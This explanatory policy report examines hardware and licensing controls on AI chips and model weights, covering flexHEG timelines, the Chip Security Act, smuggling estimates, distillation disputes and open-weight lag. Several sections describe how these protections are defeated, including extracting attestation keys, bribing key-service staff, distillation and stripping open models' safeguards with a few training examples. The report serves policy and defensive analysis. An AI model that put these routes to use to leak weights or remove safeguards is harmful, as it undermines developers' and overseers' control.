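| Confirmations required | If one state refuses to answer | If one state lies about where its landmark is |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | The chips keep working | Chips could work in the wrong country |
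| Any two | The chips keep working | The location rule still holds |
| All three | The chips stop | The location rule still holds |

Requiring two protects against a single hostile or dishonest state, but not against two that cooperate. Landmarks must be close to the chips to prove much, so the foreign states would have to put theirs in or near the hospital's country. If that country's government wanted to stop the hospital's chips, it could switch off its own landmarks and disconnect the foreign ones on its territory.

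### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would replace other chips in the development of the most advanced AI models 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer begins serious work on the flexHEG chips. If that work began in December 2026, the replacement would happen between August 2030 and late 2034.

The estimate has two parts. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years, which they call a rough figure, to add the mechanism to all the leading chip designs. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new chips' launch for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The second range comes from the research group Epoch AI's figures for the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips, which has been doubling about every ten months.

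If that growth continued, and nobody threw any chips away, the computing power that existed at launch would make up about 11% of the total after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. If growth slowed, old chips would matter for longer. They could still train a model as good as today's, and they could run finished models for many more years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* likewise expects data-centre chips without governance features to stay in use for a substantial transition period.

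An earlier estimate, which Ansari repeats, is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. The two ranges largely agree, but they are not independent because Aarne worked on both.

Adding parts to existing servers could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which handles traffic between servers, with one that contains a guarantee processor. They think a project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version, and that the card could be deployed in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing machines. An attacker could probably disconnect a separate card more easily than a processor inside the chip.

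### What exists in December 2026

No AI chip on sale appears to need a regulator's licence to run. Some of the parts exist separately.

| Part | What exists |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware with rollback protection | Included in NVIDIA's H100 |
| Licences that unlock a chip's functions | Intel On Demand, already in commercial use by 2025 |
| Location checks | NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence estimates where chips are, for audits |
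| Enclosures that respond to tampering | Sold for small encryption devices, by IBM and Private Machines |
| Guarantee processor | An early flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use |
| Thousands of locks on one chip | A paper design |
| Approval by several governments | No prototype as of April 2026, according to Ansari |

In April 2026 Ansari rated hardware off-switches as needing research and development, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want chip-enforced licences to be part of a worldwide "pause button" for AI training, but they also accept that not all mechanisms that require hardware changes are ready.

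Progress has been lacking partly because a chip that can disable itself is harder to sell. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga proposed a reward for building such chips. At the time, companies in many countries could each import the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without an individual export licence. In the riskier countries, Burga would have cut this to 200 for ordinary chips and kept 1,700 for chips with approved security features, such as location checks or an operating licence that the issuer could revoke. The allowance was part of the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would rescind and formally removed from the regulations in November 2026. The reward would now have to be part of some other rule.

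## Weaknesses common to all three conditions

The hospital's licence has three conditions, but they all protect the same decryption key. Anyone who obtains the decrypted weights has defeated all three at once, with no need for a VPN, a false location proof or a slow clock. A thief with a one-in-ten chance of defeating each condition would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of defeating all three only if the conditions were independent.

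Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get around any single point of control, and recommends several layers. Governments could limit the computing power available for training, restrict the queries that users can run, and check who accesses leading models through the cloud. These layers act on different things, so getting past one leaves the others in place. A fourth condition on the hospital's key would not have the same effect.

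### Physical access to the machine

NVIDIA's design is not meant to protect against physical attack, yet the hospital has the servers in its own basement from the first day. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* sorts attackers into four groups by their access: those who can only send inputs and read the answers, those who control the machine's software, those who hold the device and can take electrical measurements from it, and those who have a laboratory in which to open the chip. Protected environments are meant to stop the second group, and they stop only some attackers in the third.

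In October 2025, university researchers announced that they had used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secrets, including attestation keys, from protected environments on current server processors. With an attestation key, a dishonest owner could make an unprotected machine pass as an approved one and receive the model's key on it.

The attack is harder than the price of the equipment suggests, because the attacker also needs rare skills, many hours alone with the server, and a willingness to risk breaking a machine that may have cost several hundred thousand dollars. A burglar would struggle to meet those requirements, but the server's owner could spend months on the attack.

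Sensors that erase a chip's keys when someone opens it would make tampering harder. But an attacker who can trigger them could use them to shut the machine down.

### A dishonest verifier or key holder

An attacker may find it cheaper to bribe someone at the key service. When the hospital's administrator added a diagnostic tool in November, the service rejected the changed image, whose hash began with 91d0. If the tool could copy the weights and a bribed employee added that hash to the approved list, the server's next request would pass every check, and the log would record an ordinary release.

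The usual defence is to require two people to approve each change. Suppose the service has ten administrators, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt in a given year. If any of them can change the policy alone, the chance that at least one corrupt administrator can do so is almost 10%. If two must agree, the chance that there are enough corrupt administrators to change it is about 0.4%.

The calculation assumes the ten people go wrong independently. A court order or a threat from the government could reach all of them on the same day. The developer could split the key between companies in two countries so that neither could release it alone, but either company could then stop the hospital's model by refusing to cooperate.

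A bribe is easier to discover if the service publishes every change to its approved list, because the developer can then compare the list with the images it approved. That would reveal the false entry, possibly within minutes, but the thief could copy the weights almost as quickly.

### Leaks by insiders and customers

People with authorized access can also leak the model. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). That case concerned technical secrets rather than a model's weights.

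In January 2024, a customer of the French company Mistral leaked the weights of one of its models. An anonymous user uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name Miqu, and people who tried it noticed that it answered much like an unreleased Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The leaked copy carried a watermark. Mensch did not demand that Hugging Face remove the copy, but suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

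The customer was in much the same position as the hospital, and its promises to Mistral did not bind anyone who downloaded the file. Key release would have made this leak harder, because the employee would never have had a readable file to upload.

An earlier leak shows how quickly a developer can lose control of a model once a wider group has it. In late February 2023, Meta began sending its first Llama models to researchers who had applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but by then anyone could get one.

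### How far one break spreads

The Llama and Miqu leaks each freed a model for everyone. Other breaks help only the person who makes them.

| What someone breaks | Who benefits | Whether they must repeat the work | What the defender can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secrecy of the decrypted weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | No | Look for the source of the leak |
| One machine's attestation key | Anyone who has a copy of the key | Not until the chipmaker revokes it | Revoke the key, if someone notices |
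| One chip's operating licence, by physical attack | The chip's owner | Yes, on every chip | Make the next generation harder to attack |
| A flaw in signed firmware | Owners of every chip that accepts it | Very little | Issue new firmware and stop the old version |

Unlocking many chips costs more than distributing many copies of a model's weights. If a laboratory spent $200,000 learning how to defeat a chip's operating licence, and then $5,000 on each chip, unlocking eight chips would cost $240,000, or $30,000 each, roughly the price of an advanced chip. Unlocking 10,000 would cost $50.2 million. If the laboratory instead spent the $200,000 extracting a model's weights, it could supply them to 10,000 users for almost nothing more.

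A lock that isn't very strong can still be useful if someone has to break it again on every machine. But a lock on weights has to hold on every machine that ever decrypts them, because a thief can choose the weakest machine to attack. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* recommends giving each device its own credentials, so that secrets taken from one machine don't unlock the others.

### Copying abilities from the answers

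Someone can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights, by training a new model on its answers (distillation).

Researchers at Stanford University showed in March 2023 how cheaply one model could be trained to imitate another. They used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then spent under $100 training the smallest Llama model on them. In the researchers' own small comparison, people preferred the new model's answers about as often as those of OpenAI's model. However, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later found that models trained this way copied the original's style well but gained little ability on tasks that their training examples did not cover.

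None of the hospital's three conditions would prevent distillation. Its staff could ask every question inside the country, before the deadline and on approved hardware, and keep the answers. If the hospital had paid for 100,000 summaries, it would have almost twice as many examples as the Stanford researchers used. Limiting how fast data can leave the server would hardly help either. At 100 kilobits a second, stealing the weights would take months, but copying out 52,000 summaries of 2,000 characters each would take less than two and a half hours.

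A contract can forbid distillation, and a usage budget can slow it. Anthropic's terms forbade it, yet the company found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts described earlier. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

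China rejected this the next day. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson attributed Chinese AI to "technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report for the state-run *Global Times*, adds that the advisory provided no evidence.

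The two governments are partly arguing about different things. The American agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to companies that used resellers and shared subscriptions to get round the providers' terms. The Commerce Ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address that objection. But some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Anthropic's account records support the general accusation, but the advisory is unreliable on which models were distilled from which.

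The copies may also be incomplete. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking computer systems, although it was the best open-weight model they had tested. This fits the idea that distillation copies some abilities better than others, but a model can be weak at hacking for many other reasons.

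The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual accounts and share what they find. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. A hospital ward that suddenly submits thousands of old records could look like a distiller, and a subtly worse summary might harm a patient, so a hospital should ask whether its provider alters answers in this way.

### Switching to an open-weight model

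Most users who dislike a restriction can switch to a different model instead of attacking it. How much they lose by switching depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the leading closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, so the result depends on the measurement date. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

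Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in some abilities. In cybersecurity, Barry measured a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The measured lag also depends on the test. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, so the private results may be the better guide to how a model will do on a hospital's records.

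Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government barred foreigners from using on 12 June 2026, illustrate the lag. Fable 5 scored at least 323 but less than 337 on Raschka's index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download less than five months after the order, scored 337. In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated computer networks and found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new ones (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). If the June order had stayed in force, by then it would have been withholding an ability that foreigners could get from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights nobody can recall.

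A restriction therefore protects any particular ability for a few months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle", so a developer can keep its lead by restricting each new model in turn. But the conditions on an older model soon protect little. If the hospital's model came out in October 2026, an open-weight model might match it between January and August 2027, depending on which estimate of the lag applies. After that, extending the licence with the same daily checks and extra servers would make sense only if the developer still had something to protect, such as the model's special training on medical records.

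Substitution also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning this in 2026 and decided against it. Users also need a machine that can run the model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people would have to rent access to it.

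### How many chips escape the controls

Users cannot get around a restriction on chips by switching models, but the chips can end up with people the restriction was meant to exclude.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 NVIDIA H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate for the number of physical chips is lower, about 466,000, because many were newer and faster than an H100.

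The researchers estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. They first used indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate channels, adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, and estimated 530,000 H100-equivalents. They then multiplied the number of sellers in China by how much each might sell, and estimated 700,000.

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of it. On that assumption, 100,000 known chips would imply a total of between 125,000 and a million. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but that figure is also uncertain, because courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

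Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The think tank CNAS estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

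Using government, trade and company records, the non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips in about six months for $1.7 million, often as part of much larger contracts. It also found another 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. These amounts are tiny compared with the national estimates, and C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the true volume. The findings are more useful as evidence of the routes, because they come from documents rather than a model.

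C4ADS also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs, but NVIDIA counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If the other 50,000 or so went to China, NVIDIA's inspection detected the diversion only after it had happened.

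Trade statistics suggest larger flows of smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

None of these figures includes the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

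### What the restrictions cost different users

The same restriction can stop one user completely and merely annoy another.

| User | Most likely way round | What the restriction costs them | Effect on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | An open-weight or leaked model | A few months' wait, and the price of renting a machine | Prevents attacks on hardware, but only delays access to the abilities |
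| A company with a reputation to lose | A lawful switch to an open-weight model | Audits, slower updates, extra servers or a weaker model | Usually prevents it |
| A smuggling network | Chips bought through front companies | Middlemen, false paperwork and the risk of prison | Delays it, and sometimes reveals it afterwards |
| A state | An insider, a laboratory attack or large-scale distillation | Money, skilled staff, months of work and embarrassment if caught | Delays it, and may reveal it |

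Smugglers can pass their costs on to buyers. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so $100 million buys perhaps half to two-thirds as much computing power as it would lawfully. The markup limits buyers even though it stops no individual sale. Smugglers also benefit from a long supply chain, in which a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that enforcement cannot prevent smuggling entirely and should aim to disrupt the large rings. Location checks would give investigators leads and raise smugglers' costs, but he thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling those costs would deter.

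For a state, the delay may matter more than the money needed to get around the restriction. If an intelligence service needs six months to recruit an insider, open-weight developers may have nearly matched the model by the time the service gets it. That would be enough if the restriction's designers wanted only a six-month delay.

The hospital belongs in the second row, but its staff don't all have the same reasons for caution. Mistral's customer also had a business relationship to protect, but the employee who uploaded the model evidently gave that relationship less thought.

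## Whether models should be restricted this way

The hospital group accepted its licence conditions because it could not otherwise have had the model. The case for imposing such conditions more widely depends on more than whether the locks work. It has five premises:

1. Some uses of AI are more dangerous in certain places, at certain times or on certain machines.
2. The condition that someone can measure follows that danger closely.
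3. The restriction holds long enough to matter.
4. Whoever controls the rule will not abuse it.
5. The restriction costs less than the alternatives, which are offering only a hosted model, releasing the weights openly, or relying on inspectors.

The argument is sound only if all five premises are true. Someone who thinks each is 80% likely, independently of the others, should think the argument is only about 33% likely to be sound. The premises can hold for one restriction and fail for another, so it helps to test them on a real proposal. The Chip Security Act, the bill before Congress on locating exported AI chips, is the best candidate because both sides have argued about it in detail for 18 months.

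### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025. It covers the chips used in AI data centres but not consumer hardware, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*).

The committee's version gives everyone more time. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, compared its deadlines with those of the original. The last column assumes that the Act becomes law in mid-December 2026.

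| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 text | Latest date under the March text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a way to verify that nobody has diverted them | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce finishes assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

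The Commerce Department could act sooner. It could also ask for less than the table suggests, because the March text requires the first step only as far as practicable, using techniques feasible when the Act becomes law.

The March text accepts alternatives to pings, including periodic on-site audits. Supporters and critics disagree over who would choose the method. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that companies would. Rehman reads the text as leaving the choice to Commerce. The wording supports Rehman's reading, since it tells the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism. A company planning on two inspections a year might therefore have to install ping software.

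On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Five days later, negotiators published a defence bill that includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the defence bill was due before the House Rules Committee on 9 December and would then go to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the export controls within days.

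The Chip Security Act would check where chips are but would not disable them, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would keep working after it failed its check. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's page campaigning for the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

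The campaigners also say that the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms, but the clause they quote means only that the bill does not require kill switches. Chipmakers could still add them, and Congress could require them later.

### When place, time or hardware changes the danger

Restricting where a model runs does not make its answers less dangerous, since a recipe for a nerve agent is equally dangerous anywhere. Location and hardware matter more for theft, because some servers are easier for a thief to reach than others, and for anything that takes many chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, compares advanced AI chips with the fissile material that states already guard. One chip cannot train a leading model, but tens of thousands in one place can, just as a bomb takes more than a speck of uranium.

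The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that commercial chip sales threaten national security no more than sales of jetliners and pickup trucks. This is plausible for a single server, but it is a poor answer to people who worry about a government assembling thousands of them. The Action Fund replies that NVIDIA's chips have already been found in Chinese military systems.

A better objection is that the number of chips needed for a given task keeps falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Stanford University's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A rule based on large quantities of hardware can restrict the newest abilities, but it becomes less effective as those abilities get cheaper to run.

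The case for time limits is clearest in cybersecurity. A model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have repaired those flaws. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 only to partners working on defence, and giving defenders a head start of a few months in this way can make the model less harmful when others get it.

These arguments support only some of the hospital's conditions. Requiring approved hardware makes theft harder. The border restriction matters if the developer fears a foreign court or government, but a summary of a patient's records is no more dangerous abroad. The expiry date mostly protects the developer's income.

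### Whether the condition follows the danger

Location is a good measure of smuggling, such as when a chip that should be in Malaysia is in China, but a worse measure of who benefits from the chip. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American cloud company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters can reply that nobody proposed location as the only test, and that location checks on the machine would work alongside the November 2026 rule on remote access, which covers the tenant. That reply works if somebody enforces both. Supporters who make it also concede that knowing where chips are reveals little about how they are used, which is why Hoefer would rather Congress focused on vetting customers and watching resellers.

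Missing responses cause more trouble than wrong ones. CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and that some data centres have no outside connection. If smugglers have diverted 2,000 of 100,000 exported chips, and a tenth of the other 98,000 are idle or offline on the day of the check, then 9,800 legitimate chips will fail to respond along with the 2,000 smuggled ones. About 83% of the chips that fail to respond would therefore be legitimate.

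This matters because the bill has changed and its supporters' material does not reflect the change. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says companies would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Under the March text that Rehman quotes, companies would have to report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. They would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, but a chip could then be reported just because it did not respond.

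Whether the system is usable would depend on how long that "reasonable time" is. With a limit of one day, Commerce would receive thousands of reports about idle machines. A limit of one month would eliminate most of those reports, because most working chips come online at some point, and inspectors could visit spare chips in storage. But a month is long enough to ship a server to another continent, install it and start using it.

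### Whether it holds long enough

Hoefer argues that smugglers could route pings through proxy networks or disable them fairly easily. Proxies would not defeat a check based on distance because, as Dorsey notes in defending the bill, attackers can only add delay. Hoefer is right that pings could be disabled, but under the March text a disabled check is itself reportable. Neither writer discusses copying a signing key, which would defeat the check more completely.

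The industry's main objection has been that the technology is unproven. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers including NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that although NVIDIA's representatives had never put anything in writing, their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

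NVIDIA's conduct supports Foster's account, which would be weak evidence alone because he supports the bill and nobody recorded the conversations. The campaigners quote the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and it has since decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign companies that rent out its chips. In his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), NVIDIA's chief executive says that the company has deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. NVIDIA had long played down the problem, but *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told the same hearing he believed people were smuggling computers containing its chips into China.

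The claim that tracking is infeasible has become harder to defend, but it is fairer to say that tracking is untested at scale. Industry groups asked Congress not to pass a law before a full review of feasibility and standards (Transformer), and CSIS suggests that NIST, the government's standards body, should run one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls part of this demand a trap, because nobody can validate a system at global scale without first deploying it at global scale. A review could still test a few thousand chips at known locations, which would take months and would show how often chips fail the location check even though they are where their owners say they are.

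Even a reliable check would spread slowly. The March text applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, so a chip already in a Malaysian data centre is covered only if it moves or changes hands. If the first requirement takes effect in December 2027 and the world's stock of AI computing power keeps doubling every ten months, chips sold before then will still supply about half of that power in October 2028 and a quarter in August 2029.

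CSIS notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models with a mixture of chips bought before the export controls, permitted imports and smuggled hardware. It concludes that controls can delay China's progress but not decisively block it. Whether that is enough depends on the purpose of the controls, and many supporters would accept it because delay is what they want. But a delay is useful only if people use it. Six months achieves very little unless hospitals and power companies repair their software in the meantime.

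### Who could abuse the rule

Different arrangements give different people the power to stop the hospital's software.

| What the hospital uses | Who can stop it from a distance | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | The provider, or a government that gives the provider orders | Within hours, as in June 2026 |
| An encrypted model with a 24-hour lease | Whoever runs the key service, or a government with power over them | Within 24 hours |
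| Any model on chips that need an operating licence | Whoever signs the licences | When the current licence runs out, just under six days in Petrie's example |
| An open-weight model on chips with only a location check | Nobody | Does not apply |

Because the Chip Security Act would leave the hospital in the last row, much of the argument about kill switches concerns what might follow the Act. NVIDIA's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The campaigners answer that they agree, and that ping software cannot alter a chip's performance or read its data. They are right about pings, but their answer doesn't address the worry that a government that has put one kind of control into chips will find it easier to add another.

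Some evidence supports that worry. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* notes that the Senate bill orders a study of ways to "modify the functionality" of chips that someone has acquired illicitly. It calls this in effect a kill switch and warns that attackers who learned to exploit the mechanism could disable chips in hospitals and infrastructure. The bill's section orders only a study, but that suggests lawmakers may consider requiring such a mechanism later.

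Foster has openly said he wants stricter controls. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* reported that his 2025 plan included preventing chips without a proper export licence from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs. These licences would be verified before a chip could connect. Under that bill, the hospital would move up one row in the table.

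The promise of privacy has a similar gap. The campaigners say location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report, but according to Rehman, section 6(c) of the March text would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could later help verify an international treaty, though a foreign user such as a hospital might not want to be listed in it.

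China has objected loudest. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal their location or let someone disable them remotely. NVIDIA denied that there were any backdoors. China would oppose tracking however well it was designed, because China is the country these controls are meant to exclude, but any buyer could object to remote disabling.

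Friendly countries have also objected to American control over other products they buy. CSIS reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidered or withdrew from buying the F-35 fighter, partly because of American control through its software and partly because of rising costs. European politicians made the same complaint about AI models when they spoke of a "kill switch" after the June 2026 order. One precaution is to buy from rival suppliers at the same time. According to a Techkoll headline on 9 December, Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology. Either supplier would find it hard to shut down both systems alone.

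The designers of flexHEG take the danger of abuse more seriously than most supporters of export controls do. But the hospital would still depend on a majority of the governments that sign the rules for any work beyond the baseline that a chip may always do, and a country without a vote would have to trust them. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposes an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is a reason for caution, since that agency can inspect a reactor and report what it finds but cannot shut it down.

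On present evidence, this premise is the weakest of the five when applied to enforcement, but fairly easy to defend when applied to checking. The June order came with almost no warning, and Commerce kept the power to reimpose it. A government that used a legal power this way might well use a technical one the same way, and the owner of a locked chip cannot get a court to restart it within a couple of days.

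### What the alternatives cost

Pings are cheap even at the highest estimate for a network of landmarks, $12.5 million a year. That comes to about $125 per chip per year if spread over the roughly 100,000 GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. CSIS says that designing an advanced AI chip costs more than $500 million. Exporters would also have to pay for lawyers, audits and staff to handle incidents, and nobody has estimated those costs well.

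The bigger drawback may be lost customers. CSIS argues that buyers could turn to chipmakers in Europe or Israel that seem more neutral. It cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. Foreign companies advertised rival products as free of such access. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that pings need no new hardware, cannot read data and involve no secret government programme. These differences are real, but buyers act on what they believe about a product, and a hospital director in Jakarta who has read about American kill switches may not look into how a ping differs from a backdoor.

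Supporters also expect tracking to increase sales. The 2025 Senate bill says that tracking could allow more flexible export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without tracking, the government must either block exports to risky regions or tolerate smuggling. This is a good argument in the case of a buyer in Malaysia who would otherwise get nothing. But it depends on the government relaxing its controls once tracking works, and nothing in the passages that supporters quote requires that.

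The obvious alternative for models is to offer only a hosted version. This prevents the model from being stolen from customers and costs the developer little, but it excludes customers such as hospitals whose records cannot leave the building, and it makes everyone else dependent on the provider. Some countries would be much more dependent than others. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research that found public cloud regions with GPUs in only 30 countries. The United States and China hosted 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world hosted 52. For a country with no such region, an open-weight model on ordinary servers may be the only way to run advanced AI under its own laws.

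Open release has other advantages. Huang argues that open models help researchers examine AI and improve its safety, though NVIDIA sells the chips that people run them on. A customer with a downloaded copy doesn't have to fear an order like the one of June 2026. But anyone can strip out an open model's safeguards. The paper notes that researchers removed safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20, both on an open model and through OpenAI's own service. Keeping the weights on the provider's servers therefore doesn't by itself make a model safe. But a provider can watch for such training requests and refuse them, which nobody can do for a downloaded copy.

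*The Open-Weight Paradox* also argues that restriction may increase danger by driving users to places where nobody supervises them. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden AI tools. The survey shows that people evade bans, but not that bans increase danger, because it did not compare organisations that had bans with similar ones that didn't. The argument is more convincing for restrictions that offer no lawful substitute, and the paper itself predicts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can audit them.

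A developer that starts with a conditional licence can still publish the weights later, but open release can't be reversed. When the danger is uncertain, that is a strong reason to begin with conditions but a weak reason to keep them. A licence could set a date for making the weights public unless the developer finds a specific danger, which would let the hospital plan for the period after 31 December.

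### Which disagreements are about facts

Some of these disputes would end, or at least shrink, if somebody collected the right evidence.

| Disputed claim | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Pings can locate chips reliably in ordinary data centres | The share of chips at known locations that fail a month of checks |
| Tracking makes smuggling harder | The price of smuggled chips in China before and after tracking begins |
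| Tracking drives buyers away from American chips | Purchases by countries that can choose between suppliers |
| Restricting models pushes users towards less supervised ones | What the same users ran before and after losing access |

Commerce could collect the first two in the Act's first year, and the figures would be more useful than more letters between campaigners and trade associations.

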